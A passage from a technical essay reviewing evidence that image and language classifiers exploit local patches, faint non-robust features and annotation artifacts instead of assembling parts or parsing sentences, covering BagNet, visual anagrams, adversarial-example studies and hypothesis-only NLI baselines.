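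Suppose a picture has four patches, and their scores for "dog" are 2, 1, 0 and -1. The average is 0.5 whatever order the patches are in, so scrambling them can't change the answer. By the same arithmetic, a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. Real patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph and shuffling the pieces creates new patches along the seams, which can shift the average a little.

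Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, on pictures 224 pixels wide. The right class was among the top five guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures with 17-pixel patches, which matches AlexNet, and for 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. The 33-pixel BagNet's first guess is right for 61% of pictures, compared with 76% for the standard ResNet-50. So on at least 15% of the pictures, ResNet-50 is right and this BagNet is wrong. ResNet-50 may be using the arrangement of parts, or just recognising parts too large for a 33-pixel patch.

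Because BagNet adds up the patch scores, it is easy to look up which patches determined an answer. Many of them show parts of objects, not just surfaces. BagNet detects flamingos by their beaks, and typewriter keys often count as evidence for a handheld computer. BagNet often identifies the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold the fish up.

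### How close ordinary networks came to this

BagNet shows that the data allow a network to classify images while ignoring how their parts are arranged. To find out whether ordinary networks do something similar, Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNet in several ways.

One comparison tested whether separate regions of a picture contribute independently to its classification. Blanking out several distant patches together reduces BagNet's evidence by exactly the sum of the reductions from blanking out each one alone. In a network that checks how parts fit together, these effects should not simply add up, because the evidence from a wheel would depend on whether there is also a frame. The effects in VGG-16 were close to additive for regions more than about 30 pixels apart, while those in deeper and more accurate networks were less so.

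In another test, they scrambled pictures with a texture-synthesis method that matches Gram matrices and ignores position. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The method doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets (another family of deep convolutional networks), for reasons not fully understood, so this result can't be extended to them.

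They also used BagNet's scores to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 most important squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about an eighth of the picture, reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. BagNet with 17-pixel patches identified the important areas better than four standard methods that had access to the network being tested. The networks evidently depend on many of the same patches as BagNet, but they could combine them differently. Together, the comparisons make a good case that VGG-16 largely adds up local evidence, and a weaker case that the deeper networks do.

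This complicates the argument that such networks skip the engineer's stages, because engineers had already designed systems that add up local evidence. Before deep learning, the most successful systems for large-scale object recognition were bag-of-features classifiers and their extensions. They extracted local features, grouped similar ones into a vocabulary of "visual words", counted how often each word occurred in a picture and classified the picture from those counts. These systems reached up to 75% top-five accuracy on ImageNet without recording where anything was. BagNet is close to this design, though it has no explicit vocabulary, and Brendel and Bethge suggest that much of the progress since then came from better tuning, not a different strategy. If they are right about VGG-16, it skipped the stages that assemble parts into objects and learned roughly the method that engineers had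 used in bag-of-features systems.

### Silhouettes with the parts in the wrong places

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether AlexNet and VGG-19 use the arrangement of parts. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, so that shape and surface conflicted. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five pictures and the surface for four. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, summarises this as the networks classifying by texture, but VGG-19's first choice matched neither shape nor surface for the other 31 pictures.

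The networks did better on plain black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right class among its top five for 20 of the 40, of which 13 were manufactured objects and seven were animals. That fell to seven when the same silhouettes were white on black, and to nine when they were red on white. Its guesses for a red cannon, for example, included a fire engine.

The network's errors on the black silhouettes made the team suspect that it was using short stretches of contour. When they simplified a bear's outline into mostly straight lines, the network's guesses included "warplane" and "studio couch", which resemble a bear only in small pieces of their edges. This would also explain why the network did better on manufactured objects, since a hammer's claw is distinctive by itself but animals' legs look much alike.

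To test this idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and rearranged the parts. The correct class stayed in the network's top five for five of the six. The exception was a shirt, though "sweatshirt" was in its top five. Ten students who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second named only 28% of them correctly (according to the paper's table; its text says 23%). The team then gave the original six silhouettes jagged edges without changing their overall shapes. VGG-19 failed on all six, while ten other students named 92% of them correctly.

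The contrast with people is striking, but Baker and colleagues go too far in concluding that these networks have no access to global shape. They tested one network on six pictures and counted an answer as correct if it was among the network's top five of 1,000 classes. The network gave the right class on average 2.26 times as much probability for intact silhouettes as for rearranged ones, so rearrangement had an effect. Some of that effect may come from damage to local contours, which the team acknowledges was unavoidable.

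The failure on jagged edges is even weaker evidence about whether VGG-19 assembles parts. An engineered pipeline that found parts by their smooth contours and then checked their arrangement would also fail on these images, because its first stage would find no parts. The failure shows that VGG-19 needs intact local contours, but it would need them whether or not it then combined them.

The team also suspected that the networks don't separate an object from its background, and so treat its boundary like any other edge. More recent evidence suggests that some other networks do separate them. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to tell whether each patch of a natural scene belonged to the object or the background, and the probes succeeded on all 25 vision transformers tested. They did far better than guessing from a patch's position in the frame,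 and much better than probes on networks with random weights, so the transformers had learned the distinction. The probes don't show that the transformers use it to classify images, and VGG-19 may lack it.

### The same pieces, two animals

Rearranging the pieces of a camel picture usually leaves no recognizable object, so it is hard to call a network wrong if it still answers "camel". *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* avoids this problem by using pictures that show a different animal when rearranged. For example, one set of 16 square pieces forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

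The team made these pairs with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once with the canvas as it stood, to make a wolf, and once with its squares rearranged, to make an elephant. The team put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first, so each step improved both pictures. The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal, all in the same black paint on a grey background.

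A network gets a pair right only if it names both animals, choosing among the nine, which random guessing would do for 1 pair in 81. A classifier that averaged over the 16 pieces and ignored the seams would never get a pair right, because it would give both pictures the same answer. A network could still distinguish the pictures by their seams. BagNet is a good check on this because its small windows cross the seams, and it scored close to chance.

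| Network | First guess right on ImageNet | Both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41% | 3% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55% | 1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61% | 6% |
| Vision transformer trained on class labels (ViT-B/16) | 76% | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels | 84% | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text | 75% | 78% |

The team tested 86 trained networks. The DINOv2 models and relatives of CLIP, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, did best, and the highest scores approached those of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. The standard ResNet-50 scored 17%, or 12 pairs out of 72. This is poor but well above both chance and BagNet's score, so even this network is somewhat sensitive to how the pieces are arranged.

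SigLIP and the label-trained transformer have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagrams. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. A high shape bias is a poor guide too, because training on stylised pictures raises it but had little or no effect on the anagram score. In a separate experiment, *The Shape of Events* (2026) found that a network trained on stylised pictures lost accuracy about as fast as an ordinary one when the patches of a picture were shuffled or rotated. Both results fit the suspicion that networks trained this way rely on fragments of contour.

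The anagrams are limited to paintings of animals, the kind of object for which Baker's silhouettes gave the worst results, and arrangement may matter less for recognising a hammer. They are also unusual pictures, although the team reports that networks with low scores could still recognise single images from the pairs. The set seems large enough, since its scores correlated at 0.99 with those the team got when it repeated the test with 1,440 pairs.

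### Inside the networks that succeed

A vision transformer can compare distant parts of a picture only through attention, the mechanism by which the vectors for different patches exchange information. The team restricted this exchange in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could receive information only from patches at most one or two steps away. In the other, it could receive information only from patches further away. The summary vector could still receive information from every patch.

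Restricting the middle layers to nearby patches sharply lowered the anagram score, while restricting them to distant patches made almost no difference. But a patch has at most a dozen neighbours within two steps, so the first restriction cut off about 95% of the picture and the second only about 5%. Restricting the early or late layers to nearby patches did less harm, as did restricting the label-trained transformer, which is poor at anagrams. These results are more telling because they show that the loss depends on where in the network patches exchange information, and that it is greatest in a network that is good at the task.

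The team also compared the activations for different pictures, layer by layer. In the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP model, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar activations even if they showed different animals. Past the middle of the network, activations for two pictures of the same animal became more similar, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. An engineer would expect this order, with local pieces first and the whole object later. In ResNet-50, however, shared pieces made activations more similar than a shared animal did, even in the last layers.

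A network doesn't seem to need training without labels or with captions to solve the anagrams. Among label-trained versions of the same transformer, the standard one, which learns a separate code for each position in the picture, solved 24%. Versions that encode the positions of patches relative to one another solved 39% to 53%. These networks were trained separately, so other differences between them may have contributed.

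*When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), describes how the successful networks might do this. They preserve the spatial layout of the patches into their deeper layers, while the content of each patch comes to reflect what surrounds it. When the team removed the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers, the anagram score collapsed. An assembly stage would need both kinds of information, and the networks do use what passes between the patches. But blocking all of that exchange removes much more than the arrangement of parts. A more specific test would change only the encoded position of a single part, such as the elephant's head, and check whether the answer changes as it does when the head moves in the picture.

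## Do networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see?

People can see cues such as surfaces and loose parts, but a network might also reach right answers through patterns too faint for people to notice. No engineer would have designed a stage to find those patterns. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters very slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a famous case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that people can't see.

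The standard attack, projected gradient descent, works like training, except that it adjusts the picture and holds the weights fixed. To make the network label a picture of a dog as an aeroplane, the attack calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the network's error if "aeroplane" were the right answer. It then changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers this error, and repeats. If the picture ends up further from the original than a set limit, ε, the attack brings it back to the limit. Researchers measure this distance either by the largest change to any one pixel value or by the Euclidean length of the whole change.

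Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, often fool other networks that were trained separately. This would be hard to explain if they exploited accidental flaws in a single network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attacks exploit patterns that actually predict the label, so different networks tend to learn the same ones.

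### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The team defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and E stands for the average over the data.

- A feature is *ρ-useful* if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero. In other words, it correlates with the label.
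- A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful* if E[inf_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero. Here δ ranges over all permitted changes to the image, and inf picks the one that does the most damage. The feature still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change to every image.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

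In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness, so it does not favour robust features over fragile ones. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the permitted variation that most increases the loss, which penalises reliance on fragile features.

Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on which changes to the input are permitted, not on whether people can see the feature. Researchers usually permit only changes too small to notice, but people may still be able to see a feature that those changes disrupt.

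### Ten thousand weak inputs

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, credits Tsipras and colleagues with the idea that many weak features can combine into one that is both highly predictive and easy to reverse.

Suppose an image has a label of 1 or −1 and consists of 10,000 independent inputs, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a variance of 1. The sign of any one input matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of the inputs has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Shifting every input by 0.06 against the label is a tiny change compared with each input's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean of the average to −0.03 times the label, so the sign of the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the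 time.

Goh gives a general formula for features of this kind, which are weighted sums of the inputs. If a is the list of weights, then

robust usefulness = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ.

When ε limits the change to each input, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for an average. The denominator ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over both classes together, here about 0.032. An attack with ε = 0.06 reduces the average's usefulness by 1.90, from 0.95 to −0.95.

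Suppose the image also has one strong input, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Its usefulness is 0.90, and the same attack lowers that only to 0.84. A classifier that combines all the inputs optimally still relies almost entirely on the weak ones, and the strong input can affect its answer in fewer than 1% of cases. After the attack, this classifier is wrong nearly every time, even though the strong input still predicts the label well.

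Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in real pictures of trucks and frogs. He split the variation in the pictures into separate directions, from broad patterns to fine detail, and measured how useful and how robust each one was. The fine-detail directions were less useful and less robust. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, but combining all the non-robust directions produced a feature that was.

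### Rebuilding CIFAR-10

To find out whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and his co-workers built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and trucks. They trained a new network on each set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test pictures. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Accuracy under attack (Euclidean, ε = 0.25) |
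|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Robustified | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Non-robust | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Mislabelled, random targets | 63.3% | – |
| Mislabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | – |

#### The robustified and non-robust sets

The robustified set is meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training picture x, the team started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted its pixels to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖, where x_r is the adjusted picture and g gives the network's activations in the last layer before the output. They gave x_r the label of x. The starting picture's class is unrelated to this label, so whatever predicts the label should come from the matched features.

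Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that withstood many attacks. Because the team changed only the pictures, this proves that the vulnerability doesn't come from the training method alone. But the pictures may still contain some non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under these attacks, the network trained on robustified pictures was only 2% accurate, compared with 62% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks on the first network seemed to exploit non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robustified pictures still contain them.

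Ilyas and his co-workers built the non-robust set in the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network. The resulting pictures look mostly like the random ones they started from, so many of the labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, but had almost no resistance to attack. This shows that a network can learn the task from pictures whose visible content would mislead a person. But the experiment doesn't isolate the non-robust features, because an ordinary network presumably uses robust features too, and matching its activations can carry over both kinds.

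#### The mislabelled sets

The two mislabelled sets come closer to isolating the predictive patterns that people cannot see. For the random-target set, the team chose a class at random for each picture, altered the picture until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck" and contain a faint pattern that makes the network classify it as a truck. The Euclidean length of the change was at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, a change of 0.5 would shift each value by about two steps out of 255.

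A network trained on these pictures scored 63.3% on ordinary ones. The faint changes must therefore contain information that also predicts the classes of ordinary pictures. If they had reflected only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful.

In the fixed-target set, the target was always the next class in the list, so every frog was labeled "horse". The visible content therefore predicted the new label perfectly, but a network that learned to answer "horse" whenever it saw a frog would get almost every ordinary test picture wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right, which shows that networks can learn the faint patterns even when a visible cue predicts the label perfectly.

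This amounts to a cue-conflict test. In an ordinary picture of a frog, the visible content now suggests "horse" to the network, while any faint frog pattern suggests "frog". The network gave the true class, which matches the faint patterns, for 43.7% of the test pictures and the next class, which matches the visible content, for 16.2%. Of the answers that matched either class, 73% followed the faint patterns.

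That share probably overstates how much an ordinary network relies on them. The attack strengthened the faint patterns until they fooled the first network, so they may have been stronger in the training pictures than in nature. A control experiment shows that the visible content was easy enough to learn. When the team built the fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool, the new network gave the true class for 5.8% of ordinary pictures and the next class for 65.5%.

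The results also hold for larger images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a larger permitted change to each image, training on the random-target set gave 87.9% accuracy and training on the fixed-target set gave 64.4%. Crawford and colleagues' replication on CIFAR-10 gave 62.0% and 33.4%.

The experiments also help to explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. Ilyas and his co-workers trained five kinds of network on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. When the same kinds were trained on ordinary pictures instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the fixed-target set.

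### Leaks, copies and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies from the original team. One comment, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), questions the random-target result because an attack can slightly strengthen a robust feature without reversing it. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero among them. After the attack it averages 0.1, and a network can learn from that small difference.

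To measure this leak, Goh took ten robust features from a simple linear classifier and trained another linear classifier on the random-target set using only those features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the original paper's ImageNet result; its CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%.) More complex robust features might have leaked more. On the fixed-target set, the same method scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the point and say they designed the fixed-target set partly to address it. The fixed-target result is more reliable because the robust features in that set strongly indicate the wrong class, and an attack too small to reverse them can't make them useful.

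Another comment suggested that the second network copies the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom and his co-workers reply that it can't be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They add that if it copies features, that is what they claim, because features that didn't predict the classes of ordinary pictures wouldn't help on the test.

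#### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) is the comment most relevant to interpreting adversarial examples. A standard attack that alters a picture of a dog to get the label "aeroplane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten other networks on the same task. He then looked for changes that made the attacked network label the picture "aeroplane" while the other ten still labelled it "dog". He did this by minimising the attacked network's error on the target class plus the others' average error on the true class.

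These attacks succeeded 99% of the time on the network they targeted but fooled a newly trained network less than 2% of the time. A standard attack under the same Euclidean limit fooled a new network 82.5% of the time. When Nakkiran used his attacks to build a fixed-target set, a network trained on it gave the true class for only 2.8% of ordinary pictures and the next class for 70.8%. So a network can have adversarial examples that reflect no useful pattern in the data.

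Nakkiran also showed how such flaws can arise. He made a dataset of all-black and all-white squares with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can classify these squares correctly even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.9. But once a ResNet-18 had fit nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so its weakness came from fitting the wrong labels rather than from a fragile pattern in the squares.

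Engstrom and his co-workers reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. This reply is sound, and Nakkiran agrees that standard attacks find features. For arguments about skipped stages, this means that fooling a network with a tiny change is not enough to show that it normally uses a hidden cue, because the change may have exploited a flaw that plays no part in the network's right answers.

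In Nakkiran's replication with standard attacks, networks learned the faint patterns under both types of limit, but they did not always rely on them more than on the visible content. The new network gave the true class more often than the next class with a Euclidean limit (33.2% against 27.3%), but less often with a limit on the change to each pixel (23.7% against 40.4%).

#### The trouble with the definition

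Both commenters criticize the formal definition. Nakkiran calls it vacuous, arguing that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Goh shows how easily they arise with an example that mixes, in equal parts, a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.9 and a useless feature that an attack can shift by 3. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, and an attack can push that to roughly −1.5. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust feature.

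Goh and the original team agree that the fixed-target experiment rules out this case, in which a feature mixes a robust part with a useless one. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the altered images would associate the robust part with the wrong class and do badly on ordinary images. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition can express, and nobody in the discussion offers a definition that does.

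### How common the two kinds of attack are

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often standard attacks exploit useful features and how often they exploit flaws in the network, which the researchers call adversarial bugs. They assumed that separately trained copies of a network learn the same useful features but have different flaws. For each successful attack on a ResNet-50, they gave the original and altered pictures to four such copies. They measured how far the copies' average answer moved and divided this by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the attack changes the copies' answer as much as switching to an ordinary picture of the other class typically would, while a score near 0 means that the attack works only on the network it targeted.

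When attacks could change each pixel value by only one step out of 255, 64% of the successful ones scored below 0.1. That share fell to 40% at three steps, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. Bugs therefore account for many of the weakest attacks, while the strongest almost always change something that other networks also respond to. The 0.1 cut-off is arbitrary, and the team expects no sharp boundary between bugs and features. Copies with the same architecture and training pictures might also share some flaws, which the method would then misclassify as features.

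Other evidence suggests the distinction between bugs and useful features is real. The team made attacks by Nakkiran's method and then applied the small random rotations, crops and changes of colour that the network had met in training. The network then returned about 86% of the altered pictures to their true class, but it still gave the false class to 95% of pictures from standard attacks. A training method that makes the error less sensitive to small changes in the weights also reduced the share of bugs, from 64% to 28% for the weakest attacks. With this method, manipulating the useful features still took as large a change as before, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled the change needed.

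### Noses, whiskers and noise

The experiments so far don't show what the faint patterns are. They could be regularities of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would look for, or they could be small pieces of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily alter. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are small pieces of visible things, and call them entangled with the robust features.

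They trained networks on mislabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the networks had learned only unrelated regularities, they should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-target network scored 21% to 23% on pictures made with adversarially trained networks. The fixed-target network scored 11% to 14%, although any robust features it had learned should have pulled it below chance. On the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%, it scored 22% to 24%.

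These results support some entanglement, but the margin on CIFAR-10 is small. This interpretation also depends on the robustified pictures containing no separate non-robust features. The method for making the pictures can't guarantee that, because it matches the features of one network and assumes that all other features stay unchanged. Crawford and her co-workers found non-robust features in such pictures and take this as further support for entanglement, since a robust feature might consist of many fragile ones. Their finding could also mean that the method lets unrelated patterns through.

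If Springer and his co-workers are right, a non-robust feature could be one that an engineer's pipeline would also use. For example, an engineer might build a whisker detector as an early stage, and a small change to the picture could fool that detector too.

Even without an adversarial attack, networks can learn from material that looks meaningless to people. In one of the *Distill* comments, networks learned to classify pictures using only their high-frequency components, the fine detail that changes rapidly from one pixel to the next. Engstrom and his co-workers welcomed this as another case of predictive information that people cannot understand.

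### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern which helps with one kind of training may still carry no important information about the image. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the 2019 method and used them to train networks in four ways. One used labels. The other three used none and had the networks match altered versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the same kind of training on natural pictures.

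With Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust pictures gave a ratio of 0.65 after training on labels but 0.14 after training to remove noise. For the robust pictures, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples made against a network trained one way also seldom fooled networks trained another way. Li and his colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training and not "truly useful".

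This finding depends on what counts as useful. The team requires a useful feature to work across several kinds of training, while the 2019 definition requires only that it predict the label. The non-robust pictures came from a network trained on labels, so they contain patterns that training on labels had picked out. Training a network to remove noise doesn't specifically reward it for preserving a faint pattern that separates frogs from trucks. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the claim that networks trained on labels use these patterns. If anything, it suggests that the patterns matter most in networks like those that replaced the pipelines, which are trained only to produce the final answer.

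### Whether people respond to the same changes

People also seem to perceive these patterns to some extent. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, one altered to push networks towards a class such as "cat" and the other altered to push them towards a different class. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, although neither did. They picked the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 and they could look for as long as they liked.

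This is a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas a network can confidently give the wrong answer. But it shows that such changes can carry some meaning for people, who may not be aware of it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, found much larger effects from small changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks. These often altered which category people reported, and could push them towards a category the researchers had chosen. Changes of the same size designed to fool ordinary networks hardly affected people's reports.

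Small changes can therefore sway both people and ordinary networks, but the two differ in which changes sway them. Whether a change is small enough to count as harmless depends partly on human vision, not only on its size in pixels.

### A second route to the answer

In the fixed-target experiment, networks learned faint patterns that lead to correct answers on ordinary pictures. A network can use these patterns without detecting an outline or an arrangement of parts. Ordinary networks may also use features that people can see.

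Springer and his co-workers' results suggest that an ordinary network responds to robust features as well as non-robust ones. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scored between 69% and 80% on most of the robustified test sets made with adversarially trained networks, while the random-target network scored no more than 23% on the same pictures. Even if some non-robust features remained in those pictures, they would account for only a small part of the ordinary network's score.

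Those features are also nearly enough to do the task. In the original experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures only from 95.3% to 90.8%. The adversarially trained network had to learn without relying on fragile patterns, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them. But it does mean that a network can reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10 in at least two ways, and an ordinary network may use both.

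However, a robust feature is not necessarily one of the stages an engineer would build. A large area of blue sky is a robust cue for "aeroplane", and a coarse texture may be one too. A network that uses robust features does not depend entirely on faint patterns, but it may still never detect an outline.

A small change that fools a network might have damaged an early stage that later ones depend on, as might have happened with VGG-19 and the jagged silhouettes. Fooling the network therefore doesn't show that its answer bypassed the outline. To tell these cases apart, researchers could attack a picture and use a probe to check which outline the network encodes. If the network's answer changed from "dog" to "aeroplane" while the probe still found the outline of a dog, the attack would have worked by another route. If the encoded outline changed too, the attack might have worked through it.

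## Do language classifiers read the sentences or exploit how the dataset was made?

In language datasets, the cues that give away an answer are ordinary words, and many are there because of how people wrote the examples. Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or leaves its truth open (labeled "neutral").

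Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI, a collection of over half a million such pairs. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and it entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock". An engineer would expect a system to work this out in three stages:

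1. It parses both sentences, which for the premise yields a woman, two men, and who is selling what and talking to whom.
2. It aligns the sentences, matching "people" with the woman and the two men, and one loading dock with the other.
3. It compares their meanings. One woman and two men make three people, so the hypothesis is true.

The same premise leaves open whether the woman sells sticks to provide for her family, and it contradicts the claim that she is not taking money for them.

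### Answering without the premise

Gururangan and his co-workers ran a partial-input test with fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. They gave it only the hypotheses and their labels, so it could not align or compare a hypothesis with its premise. It still classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection that covers more kinds of writing, it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

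The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To write a true sentence quickly, a worker could replace "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For one that might be true, a worker could add a reason, a purpose or an adjective such as "sad". For a false one, a worker could write "nobody" or say that someone active was sleeping. Cats appear often in the false sentences, probably because so many of the original photographs show dogs.

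The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick". In SNLI, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses are associated with the neutral label.

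The team measured the association between a word w and a label c with pointwise mutual information, log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]. It is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. Even the most informative words are fairly rare, so fastText's accuracy must come from many small cues. Length is another cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

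Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. It beat the most common label on six datasets and simply chose that label on the other four. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. But the network also scored 86.6% on SPR, which researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations. The best published result on SPR with both sentences was 80.6%.

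Some of this accuracy may come from world knowledge, which Poliak and colleagues distinguish from accidents of the dataset. For example, one SPR hypothesis states that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which a person could guess is true without reading the premise.

#### Systems that receive both sentences

These experiments establish only that the data permit a bypass. To see whether systems that receive both sentences use the same clues, Gururangan and his co-workers divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText had classified correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. They then tested three of the best systems of the time on SNLI:

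| System | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The team concludes that these systems rely heavily on artifacts. The drop of more than 20 points is consistent with that, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. By construction, fastText gets every hard item wrong, so a system that used only fastText's clues would get nearly all of them wrong too. These systems got around 70% right, so they must have used the premise or clues that fastText missed.

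Deleting the easy items from the training data would not solve the problem. If every contradiction containing the word "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels. Deleting the easy items would also remove real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal".

### Shared words in place of grammar

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested what networks do with the premise when they have it. They suspected that networks compare the words of the two sentences without working out how the words fit together. They described three rules of this kind, each of which often gives the right answer:

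| Rule | The premise entails any hypothesis that | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete unit in the premise's parse | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

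A network can follow the first rule without knowing the order of the words, but it would have to parse the sentence to follow the third as stated.

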